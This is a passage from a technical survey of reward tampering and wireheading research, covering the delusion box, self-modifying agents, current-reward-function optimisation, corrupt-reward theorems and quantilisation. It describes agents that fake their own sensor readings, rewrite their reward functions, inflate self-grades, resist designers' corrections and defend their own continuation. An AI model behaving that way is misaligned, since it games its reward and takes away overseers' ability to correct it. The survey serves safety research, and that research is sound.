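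The theorems also give no reason to prefer a corrupt record to an honest one that scores equally well. The proof of Theorem 21 shows only that a corruption does not stop a record from being maximal. Everitt and Hutter overstate this when they describe the theorem as showing that a reward maximiser has an incentive to use every corruption on the list. The list includes corrupting the agent's own observations, and they say elsewhere that human reward removes the incentive to do that.

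Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions that break the tie. They assume that an action that manipulates the reward is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1. They also assume that ordinary work never yields more than some bound b below 1. Manipulation is then strictly better at every step:

```
value of manipulating now   =  1/(1 − γ)
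value of working now        ≤  b + γ/(1 − γ)
difference                  ≥  1 − b  >  0
```

The second line allows for the best possible future after one step of work. If honest work could also earn 1, then b would be 1 and the proof would show no preference. The comparison uses the environment's actual probabilities, so it still doesn't show how an agent would discover the manipulation.

Africa and Ting tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which did a task and then graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward on a summarisation task rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external reward.

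Only part of the inflated grading came from the incentive. On summarisation, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75. This result fits the tie in the theorems, because a grade of 1 earns the same reward whether the answer is good or nonsense.

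These models learned by trial and error and were not Bayesian planners. Showing that a behaviour is optimal does not show that such learners will adopt it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward for relieving simulated needs. The total reward available for relieving needs had a provable cap, and solving the task was optimal at every setting checked. But in both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for resetting the needs restored the intended behaviour.

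### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had already addressed some of what the later theorems leave out, by giving the agent a specific means of corruption and asking when it would use it. Their environment has two parts, an inner environment and a delusion box. Every observation from the inner environment, including the reward, passes through the box before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The program can turn any observation into any other. Initially, the box passes everything through unchanged.

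Ring and Orseau compared four agents, which are all modelled on AIXI and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a set goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
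| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to give a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability that it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward that it expects without using the box. Ring and Orseau compare the two options on terms that favour honesty. If there is no box, they suppose that trying to use one earns nothing and that not trying earns the full reward of 1:

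```
value per step of using the box       >  P
value per step of not using the box   <  P·r̄ + (1 − P)
so the agent uses the box once           P > 1/(2 − r̄)
```

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time P exceeds 0.67, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. The threshold approaches 1 as the average r̄ does, because the box can add less reward. The agent may switch earlier, since the calculation gives only a sufficient condition.

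The goal-seeking agent uses the box if faking the evidence takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if the box can produce the right observations in 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, the agent does better using the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent.

The prediction-seeking agent can make the box output a constant, which it then predicts perfectly. It also makes fewer errors in learning that a box exists than in learning how the whole inner environment works. Both this agent and the goal-seeking agent have to replace their view of the world with invented observations. The reward-seeking agent needs to replace only the reward and can keep observing everything else.

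The knowledge-seeking agent can't use observations it wrote itself to distinguish between possible inner environments. Using the box all the time would cut off the information it values, so it has a reason to leave the box alone.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems with proofs. The inequalities for the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents are explicit, but they assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as necessary. A learner that avoids unfamiliar actions might never explore enough. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker still, because it concerns an agent that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

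### How far knowledge-seeking solves the problem

The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that it considered improbable. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that this amounts to seeking knowledge only if the environment is deterministic, as Ring and Orseau's environments are. In a random environment, an observation can be improbable just because of noise. Aslanides simulated the problem in AIXIjs, the browser-based test bed from his thesis. Two agents that sought improbable observations fixated on a source of noise and stopped exploring. An agent that valued reducing its uncertainty about the environment explored normally.

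Even a perfect knowledge-seeking agent would not do the work its designers wanted. Orseau proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that such an agent eventually explores optimally for certain ways of weighting the future. It needs no teacher because it does not seek what a teacher would reward. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their argument shows only that it pursues its own utility function without deceiving itself.

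Another reply, from *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world, so that faking an observation does not by itself raise utility. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### From self-delusion to self-preservation

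An agent with a permanent source of maximal reward can lose only its ability to keep using that source. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" agent that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

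The argument covers only this one replacement, and only for an agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think the conclusion extends to realistic agents "under reasonable circumstances" but do not prove it. The same pattern appears in Everitt and Hutter's two scenarios, where the system administrator locks everyone out and the household robot defends its power supply.

### A simulation in AIXIjs

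Aslanides built a small demonstration of self-delusion by adding a tile to the grid in which his agent looks for a reward dispenser. The tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶, whereas a dispenser in these experiments gives a reward of 100.

At first the agent explores normally. Once the special tile is within its six-step planning range, it stops looking for the dispenser and heads straight for the tile. After that, every action earns the same enormous reward, so the agent no longer has an incentive to do anything useful.

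The agent turned towards the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore shows what the agent prefers once it has a corrupt route and believes in it, but not how an agent would learn of such a route. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) later used AIXIjs to demonstrate several kinds of wireheading in versions of AIXI that are partly embedded in their environments.

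## Agents that judge plans by their current reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner compares plans by the reward signals it expects to receive, so it may choose a plan that corrupts those signals. In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter propose that an agent with a programmed reward function instead simulate the future each plan would lead to and score that future with its current reward function. They called this simulation optimisation and renamed it current-reward-function optimisation in 2019.

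Write R for the reward function the agent has when it chooses, and hₖ for the actions and observations up to step k:

```
ordinary objective           =  γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …
current-function objective   =  γR(h₁) + γ²R(h₂) + γ³R(h₃) + …
```

Suppose an agent has two plans. It can do honest work, which earns 0.7 a step, or it can rewrite its reward function to return 1 every time and then sit idle. The original function scores idling at 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 1 is worth 99, and the two objectives rank the plans in opposite orders:

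| Plan | Ordinary objective | Current-function objective |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Rewrite the function and idle | 99 | 9.9 |

Both agents can predict that the rewrite would bring an endless stream of 1s. This prediction is irrelevant to the second agent, because its objective includes neither future reward signals nor future reward functions. It would score higher if R assigned higher rewards, but R is already in place when the agent chooses, and no later action can change what R was.

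Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use the idea, in his 2007 design for the Gödel machine. This program rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current standards.

The method requires access to the reward function, so that the agent can query it about situations that haven't happened. It also seems to require a model of the world that predicts observations separately from rewards. Many practical systems are model-free, meaning they learn how much reward to expect from each action without learning an explicit model. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter saw no way for such systems to separate observations from rewards and listed this as an open problem.

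Everitt, Kumar and Hutter later tested a model-free version in a grid world (*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*). Words in the grid determine what earns reward, and the agent can push them around. The initial rule rewards diamonds, but the grid contains more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward, and then collected rocks. The current-function agent left the word alone and collected diamonds, so it earned less reward but did the intended task much better. It had learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and it maximised the one for whichever object the current rule rewarded. This method works if the designers know beforehand which quantities a rule could involve.

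### Theorem 20

For an ordinary learner, any run with a reward of 1 at every step is maximal, whatever corruption produced it. Theorem 20 of the 2018 report gives two conditions that such a run must meet to be maximal under the current-function objective. The current reward function must score every step at 1, and it must not give lower scores to histories that contain any of the types of corruption in the run.

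The proof follows from the objective's formula, which adds up scores from R alone, so a 1 from a rewritten function or an overwritten signal contributes nothing. If the run contains a corruption that R opposes, by definition some other history scores higher under R, so the run is not maximal.

The first condition is slightly too strong, because it assumes that R gives some run a score of 1 at every step. Suppose R never gives more than the 0.7 for honest work. If the agent works honestly while a fault sets every reward signal to 1, the run is maximal even though R scores each step at 0.7. The argument still establishes that a run is maximal only if no other run scores higher under R, which is enough to remove the gain from tampering.

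Removing the gain from rewriting the reward function does not give the agent a reason to leave it alone. An agent that rewrites the function and then continues its work as before gets the same score as one that never changes it. However, the agent may not continue as before, because it will choose its next actions using the new function.

### Whether the agent predicts its own change

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways of calculating the value of a policy π at time t:

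```
self-corruption aware:     E_ξ[ ũ | do(πₜ = π) ]
self-corruption unaware:   E_ξ[ ũ | do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = πₜ₊₂ = … = π) ]
```

An aware agent predicts what will happen if it adopts π now, including any events that later replace π. An unaware agent calculates as if it will follow π forever.

Suppose the working agent finds a shortcut with a reward of 0.8 under R on the first step, but taking it damages the reward function and the agent will idle afterwards. The unaware agent expects to return to work after the shortcut. It values the shortcut at 69.4 and ordinary work at 69.3, so it takes the shortcut. The aware agent foresees the idling, values the shortcut at 10.6 and keeps working.

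An ordinary learner will protect its pursuit of reward, but awareness gives it no reason to protect the designers' reward function. Its best policy is to maximise whatever reward it receives, even after the function that produces the reward changes. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider awareness useful mainly in combination with the current-function objective.

### Which agents keep their goals

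The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and found where it fails.

In their model, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each would do, which deliberately overestimates its power. They compare three agents:

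| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present policy | Gives itself a utility function that always returns 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent to modifying itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy its action installs | Makes only harmless modifications |

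The ignorant and realistic agents correspond to the unaware and aware agents of the 2018 report.

One example in the paper is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The designers want good moves, but a bug lets the agent type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. Theorem 14 proves that typing this command is optimal for the hedonistic agent, with the same proof as the theorems on maximal reward. In the worst case, the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to enjoy its score. It may instead stop caring about anything, including whether someone shuts it down. The paper doesn't determine which outcome to expect.

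Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that act identically on the world and differ only in the modification they make at one step. The agent assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, so it ignores the modification's effects when it calculates value. It may therefore wreck its own circuitry without expecting any loss.

Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof rules out installing a worse policy at each step. Because the agent considers every percept possible, installing a policy that would act worse after some percept has a lower expected value than taking the same action in the world and keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent would not do it.

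Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its value, and he shows that it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction and let the agent break ties in any way. They point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which have an optimal policy that leaves them unmodified but have no reason to prefer it.

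The theorem assumes that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about percepts depend on its self-modifications. The designers then don't have to punish self-modification, so the agent is free to install, for example, faster code that behaves the same way. The assumption fails if people can inspect the agent and treat it differently after it modifies itself.

The guarantee also covers only the sequence of actions the agent actually takes, and it protects only the utility function. The realistic chess agent would not type the command, but it might still alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Its utility function is the reward in the latest percept, and the theorem ensures that the agent keeps this goal, including any incentive to corrupt the percept.

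### The price of a protected goal

The aware agent resists changes to its reward function whether a hacker or a designer makes them, because either change would lead to behaviour that scores badly by the present function. Suppose honest work scores 0.7 a step by the present function, and the behaviour that would follow a correction by the designers scores 0.1. The agent would accept up to 193 steps of zero reward to dodge the correction if it could then return to honest work.

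Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. If the designers plan to improve the utility function as the agent learns, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. If the designers make the agent try unfamiliar actions even when this lowers its expected utility, the agent may modify itself to stop doing so.

The unaware agent accepts any change to its goal, helpful or harmful, like the earlier robot that let a software update through. It also has no incentive to improve its own software. Everitt and Hutter note in the 2018 report that if the agent has built other agents to help it, correcting its reward function may leave theirs unchanged.

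An aware agent will resist designers who try to make it unaware, but an unaware agent will not resist the opposite change. Designers who are unsure of their reward function therefore have a reason to start with an unaware agent, although it could become aware by accident and would do nothing to prevent that.

Among standard algorithms, Q-learning may be naturally unaware, because it estimates the value of an action on the assumption that the best actions will follow. Some versions of SARSA may be naturally aware, because SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, including any that result from a change to the agent.

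### Reward tampering in causal influence diagrams

The 2019 paper analyses these designs with causal influence diagrams. Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Synthese* in November 2021. They ask whether tampering is an instrumental goal, something the agent would do as a means to reward.

Everitt and Hutter divide reward tampering into two kinds. "Reward function tampering" is inappropriate influence on the function that computes the reward, and "RF-input tampering" is inappropriate influence on the information that this function receives about the world. Reward function tampering includes interfering with the feedback that trains the function and avoiding correction. An aware agent that avoids being corrected by its designers is therefore tampering, even though it leaves its reward function unchanged.

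In the diagram of an ordinary learner, a chain of arrows leads from an action through the next reward function to later rewards. The diagram of an agent that scores every future with its present function has no such direct chain. If the agent is aware, its diagram still has a longer chain, which leads from the action through the next reward function to the agent's later actions, and then to the states that the present function scores. The unaware agent's diagram lacks this chain too, because the agent plans as if it will use its present function to choose all its later actions.

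The conclusions depend on three assumptions, which appear in the diagrams as missing arrows:

| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Others can read the function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate |
| Uninformative | The reward function carries no information about how the world will change | The user's reaction to a changed function tells the agent something useful |
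| State-based | The reward for a situation does not depend on which reward function is in force at the time | The function gives points for being replaced |

If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal an aware agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. For an unaware agent, the private and state-based assumptions alone rule out any instrumental goal to influence the function. Everitt and Hutter concede that real systems may not fully satisfy these assumptions and recommend judging each case separately. Like the 2018 report, the analysis assumes the division into time steps, actions and observations. It also assumes a single fixed task that the agent learns while deployed.

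They compare the designs in another grid of rocks and diamonds, where the user wants diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between +1 and −1. An optimal ordinary learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An aware current-function agent avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. An unaware one leaves the tiles alone but doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its function and it gathers diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the user out, so it succeeds only if the user is on its route.

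### Fooling the function through its inputs

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can still give that function false information without altering the function itself. R scores a history of observations, which the agent can influence. The self-driving car with the GPS bug could still exploit the bug, because its current reward function would score an apparent arrival as a success.

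In a third version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles and earns reward for each diamond that appears in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function would do the same, because that function counts fake diamonds as real ones.

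An agent that also uses these observations to guide its actions has some reason to keep them accurate. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that reason and so strengthens the incentive to tamper.

One reply is to let the reward function use the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, such a function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, this means rewarding the agent for stepping up, stepping right and stopping. Designers who could write this function could usually program the policy directly, so the result has little practical value. A useful function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it.

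Hibbard's reply to the delusion box was to base reward on the agent's model of the world, which can help here. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can remember doing it, so its beliefs can still represent where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Changes to the agent's model also cause a problem. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that a floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would then reward a dirty floor. An aware agent may therefore try to preserve its present model, whereas an unaware agent may have no incentive to influence its model.

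The 2018 report raises a related worry that a clever agent might build new sensors and actuators, then use them to feed its original sensors false but favorable data. An ideal Bayesian agent chooses only among policies that use its original sensors and actuators, so it cannot choose a plan that needs new ones. It can still tamper with its original sensors through its original actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure that a practical system has the same restriction.

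### A wrong function, faithfully pursued

The current-function objective also doesn't correct a badly specified reward function. The boat that circles for points leaves its scoring rule intact, so it would still circle under this objective. The aware agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid also avoids the person who could fix the mistake. Everitt and Hutter say their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. One response is to keep training the function on data from people while the agent acts, but the agent could then corrupt that data.

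The method is harder to apply when a person gives the rewards by remote control, because the agent then has no reward function to query. It could still form beliefs about which function would explain the person's rewards and use those beliefs to score its plans. But some of the rewards may be corrupt, and Everitt and Hutter warn that very different accounts of what the person wants often fit the reward signal equally well.

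## What cannot be learned about values from rewards

Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it stands in the shower. Perhaps its designers like it to stand there. Or perhaps they don't, and the water short-circuits its reward sensor. Both explanations predict a reward of 1 on every visit, so no visit can favour either of them. If the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the shower is good, Bayes' rule leaves those odds where they were:

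```
new odds = old odds × P(reward of 1 | good) / P(reward of 1 | bad but corrupted)
         = 9/1 × 1/1
         = 9/1
```

After a million showers, the odds are still 9 to 1. The convergence theorem for Bayesian agents doesn't help because it guarantees accurate predictions of the reward signal, which the robot already has.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, makes the same point about scientific theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, their relative probability never changes, but this is harmless because either theory can be used to make predictions. The ambiguity does matter for the robot, because it has to decide whether to stay in the shower, and the right choice depends on which explanation is true.

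### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a formal model of this situation. They start with a Markov decision process and separate the reward the designers intend from the reward the agent receives:

```
observed(s) = C_s( true(s) )
```

Here true(s) is the intended reward in state s, between 0 and 1, and C_s is the corruption function for that state. In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1, while in an uncorrupted state it leaves the reward unchanged. The model also covers the boat that circles for points and an agent that hijacks its own reward signal. Ordinary noise is easier to handle because its errors average out over many visits, whereas a short-circuited sensor gives the same wrong number every time.

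The model makes the agent's task easier by assuming that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens without these assumptions, for example when an agent builds a delusion box around itself. They measure failure by worst-case regret in true reward.

### A limit that applies to every agent

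Theorem 11 of the paper is a "no free lunch" theorem, a type of result in which no method does well without assumptions about the problem. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of environments includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state and number of steps:

```
worst-case regret of π  ≥  ½ · (largest worst-case regret of any policy)
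```

The theorem therefore applies to AIXI and to the simplest learning algorithm alike.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward of each state is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function compensates so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two environments add up to t over t steps. In the environment with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, the agent's regret and its regret in the mirror image add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

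For example, suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower and the kitchen. Its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one environment these readings are correct, and in a second the true rewards are swapped. A robot that spends k steps in the shower loses 100 − k in the first environment and k in the second. Whatever k is, the robot loses at least 50 of a possible 100 in one of the two environments.

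With more rooms, the worst-case loss must exceed one half. Suppose there are ten rooms, the robot can move freely, and corruption makes the sensor read the same in every room. The robot spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of the rooms. If that room is the only good one, the robot loses at least 90 of the 100 points.

Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that no agent can outperform a random one. This is true if random actions spread the robot's time evenly over the rooms, but not in general. If nine out of ten actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that acts at random can lose 90 points, while one that splits its time evenly never loses more than 50.

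*When Reward Fails to Align General Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* acknowledges that the theorem is unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. The theorem is useful because it forces designers to state what they assume about that connection.

### Two Bayesian agents in an easy environment

Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that ought to make the problem manageable. At most q states are corrupt, and the designers may know that some states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab. The environment has no traps, and the agent can stay in any state. Many of the risky states, meaning those the designers have not made safe, are also good. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of at least 0.5.

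*When Reward Fails to Align General Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* then considers two Bayesian agents. The first maximises expected observed reward. The second, called the CR agent, treats observed reward purely as evidence and maximises expected true reward. The CR agent has no incentive to collect corrupt rewards, so one might expect it to do well.

Theorem 16 shows that for any number n of risky states and any q from 2 to n, there is a class of environments that meets all these assumptions and in which both agents have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n. With 100 risky states, that is a regret of 0.99 per step, where the maximum is 1.

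The proof needs only two corrupt states. Here is a case with five:

| State | Observed reward | True reward if nothing is corrupt | True reward if A and E are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

After exploring, the first agent settles in E. The CR agent does too if it thinks a high reading is more likely to be accurate than corrupt. If A and E are corrupt, both agents get 0.2 per step when they could have had 1, a regret of 0.8. A more suspicious CR agent might distrust a perfect score and settle in D, but in another environment D is the bad state and A is the good one. More experiments wouldn't help, because the agent has already observed everything it can in the environment.

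For the CR agent, the theorem assumes that in at least one environment, a single state has the highest expected true reward once the agent has seen the reward of every state. Nearly all priors satisfy this condition, though some very uniform ones may not.

This is a worst-case result, whereas a Bayesian agent aims to do well on average. If the designers of the showering robot chose its prior well, it is right to stay in the shower nine times out of ten. The theorem is about the remaining case, in which no amount of reward will correct the robot's mistake.

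### Evidence from outside the state

Both agents get stuck because they learn the reward of a state only by being in it. If a corrupt state gives a reward that is too high, they have no other evidence about its value. Everitt and colleagues call data "decoupled" if the agent can learn about the value of one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should be standing in the shower.

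In the decoupled model, the agent in state s receives a statement about the reward of some randomly chosen state. Corruption depends on where the agent is, and at most q states give false statements. Theorem 19 gives two conditions, at least one of which must hold for each state:

- the agent can observe its reward from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

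If so, and if the agent can get from any state to any other, some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time. The proof uses a majority vote, since correct reports always outnumber false ones when at most q of more than 2q sources are wrong.

The expected time is finite but can still be very long. The proof uses a random walk and bounds the expected time by 4D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states, and D is, roughly, the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. With 25 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 330 billion steps. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the CR agent tends to zero (Theorem 20). The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that maximises observed reward.

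In practice, designers seldom know the maximum number of corrupt states. They may have a rough idea of how reliable a source is, which is enough for Bayes' rule. Suppose people outside the shower give correct reports with probability 0.9, and one of them reports that the shower is bad:

```
after one report:    9/1 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/1
after two reports:   1/1 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/9
```

Two short conversations shift the odds, which a million rewards could not do. This calculation assumes that the two people's errors are independent. If both are repeating the same rumour, the second report adds nothing and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

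Without a limit on corruption, decoupled data fail too, because the agent can't distinguish accurate sources from sources that all give the same false account. The limit is most plausible for faulty sensors whose errors depend on where the agent is. It is less plausible for a supervisor who is biased about a topic wherever anyone asks, and it does not cover an agent with an incentive to alter the data.

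Everitt and colleagues think two existing proposals could meet the conditions of Theorem 19 for sensory errors. One is for the agent to learn values from stories, which it can hear almost anywhere and which can describe almost any situation. The other is for people to evaluate situations carefully from time to time, perhaps while the agent is back in the lab.

### Learning from a human in the same room

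The paper's assessment of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is less optimistic. In this setup, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Researchers disagreed about whether reward corruption could affect such a robot. Some argued that the robot uses its observations only as evidence and so has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that a human's action, like a reward signal, is only an indirect measurement of the reward function, so the robot is as vulnerable to corruption as any other learner.

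Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which it fails. Call the two states in their example a kitchen and a study. The robot can go to either room by itself, or it can wait and let the human's choice influence where they end up. Whenever it waits in the study, it sees the human choose the study, yet half the time they end up in the kitchen. Two hypotheses explain this:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
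|---|---|---|
| Room the human prefers | Kitchen | Study |
| Room the human really chooses | Kitchen | Study |
| How often the choice succeeds | Half the time | Half the time |
| What the robot sees in the study | The wrong action | The right action |

The hypotheses predict identical observations. The kitchen gives no evidence to distinguish them, because the human's choice makes no difference there. A robot that considers accurate perception more likely than faulty perception will accept hypothesis 2 and stay in the study permanently. If hypothesis 1 is true, the robot's regret is as large as possible.

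*When Reward Fails to Align General Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* suggests that cooperative learners may be less vulnerable because this example was much harder to build than one that makes an ordinary reinforcement learner fail.

### Choosing at random among good options

If outside evidence isn't available, an agent can still avoid relying entirely on the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a way to make agents optimise less hard. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

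Their bound, Theorem 23, uses the same assumptions about limited corruption and easy environments. If |S| is the number of states, then:

```
states at or above the threshold   ≥  (1 − δ)·|S|
chance of picking a corrupt one    ≤  q / ((1 − δ)·|S|)
expected true reward per step      ≥  δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)·|S|))
```

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives an average regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, while the regret of the two Bayesian agents can be close to 1 (Theorem 16). If one state in four may be corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75.

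Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser seeks out. The usual kind of random exploration isn't enough, though. If most actions lead to a corrupt state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will mostly end up there anyway. A quantiliser chooses among states instead of actions, so it doesn't matter how many ways there are to reach each state.

A quantiliser gives up some reward when nothing is corrupt. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning strategy, so the paper's guess is that a quantiliser would have to give up only about that much observed reward. The paper also includes a version for environments where the agent can't stay in one place, but its guarantee is often weak, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

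They tested the simple version in a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 and was truly worth 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps, with these average true rewards:

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
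| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and observed an average reward of about 0.92. The quantilisers did far better in most settings, although their results varied widely between runs because they commit to one tile in each run.

In the column for one goal, a quantiliser should pick the goal tile half the time and average about 0.45, because all three thresholds exclude the empty tiles. Two of the three averages are far lower, and the paper gives no explanation. The same reasoning predicts 0.60 for two goals and 0.72 for four, close to the reported averages. The bound in Theorem 23 doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles are worth very little.

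### Behaviour does not settle preferences either

Instead of using rewards, a designer could have the agent infer what people want from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This has a similar problem, because the agent needs to know how rational a person is to infer what they want. For example, a man who loses money on slot machines every Friday may enjoy gambling and be acting sensibly, or he may want to be rich and be bad at judging odds.

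*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add no information.

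Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any preferences, under some assumption about the person's rationality.

The theorem is about evidence, so it applies to every method of inference, Bayesian or not. Knowing nothing about the reward function is equivalent to seeing it through arbitrary corruption, so Armstrong and Mindermann can apply Theorem 11 of the 2017 paper. Any policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf has at least half the maximum regret under some reward function that fits the evidence.

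### Why simplicity does not help

No-free-lunch theorems usually lose their force once one assumes that simple explanations are more likely, as AIXI does. A planner that ignores its input looks like the sort of contrivance that such a prior would penalise. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Using AIXI's measure of simplicity, program length, they compare sensible accounts of a person with three degenerate ones:

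| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Wants to avoid everything they do and always errs |

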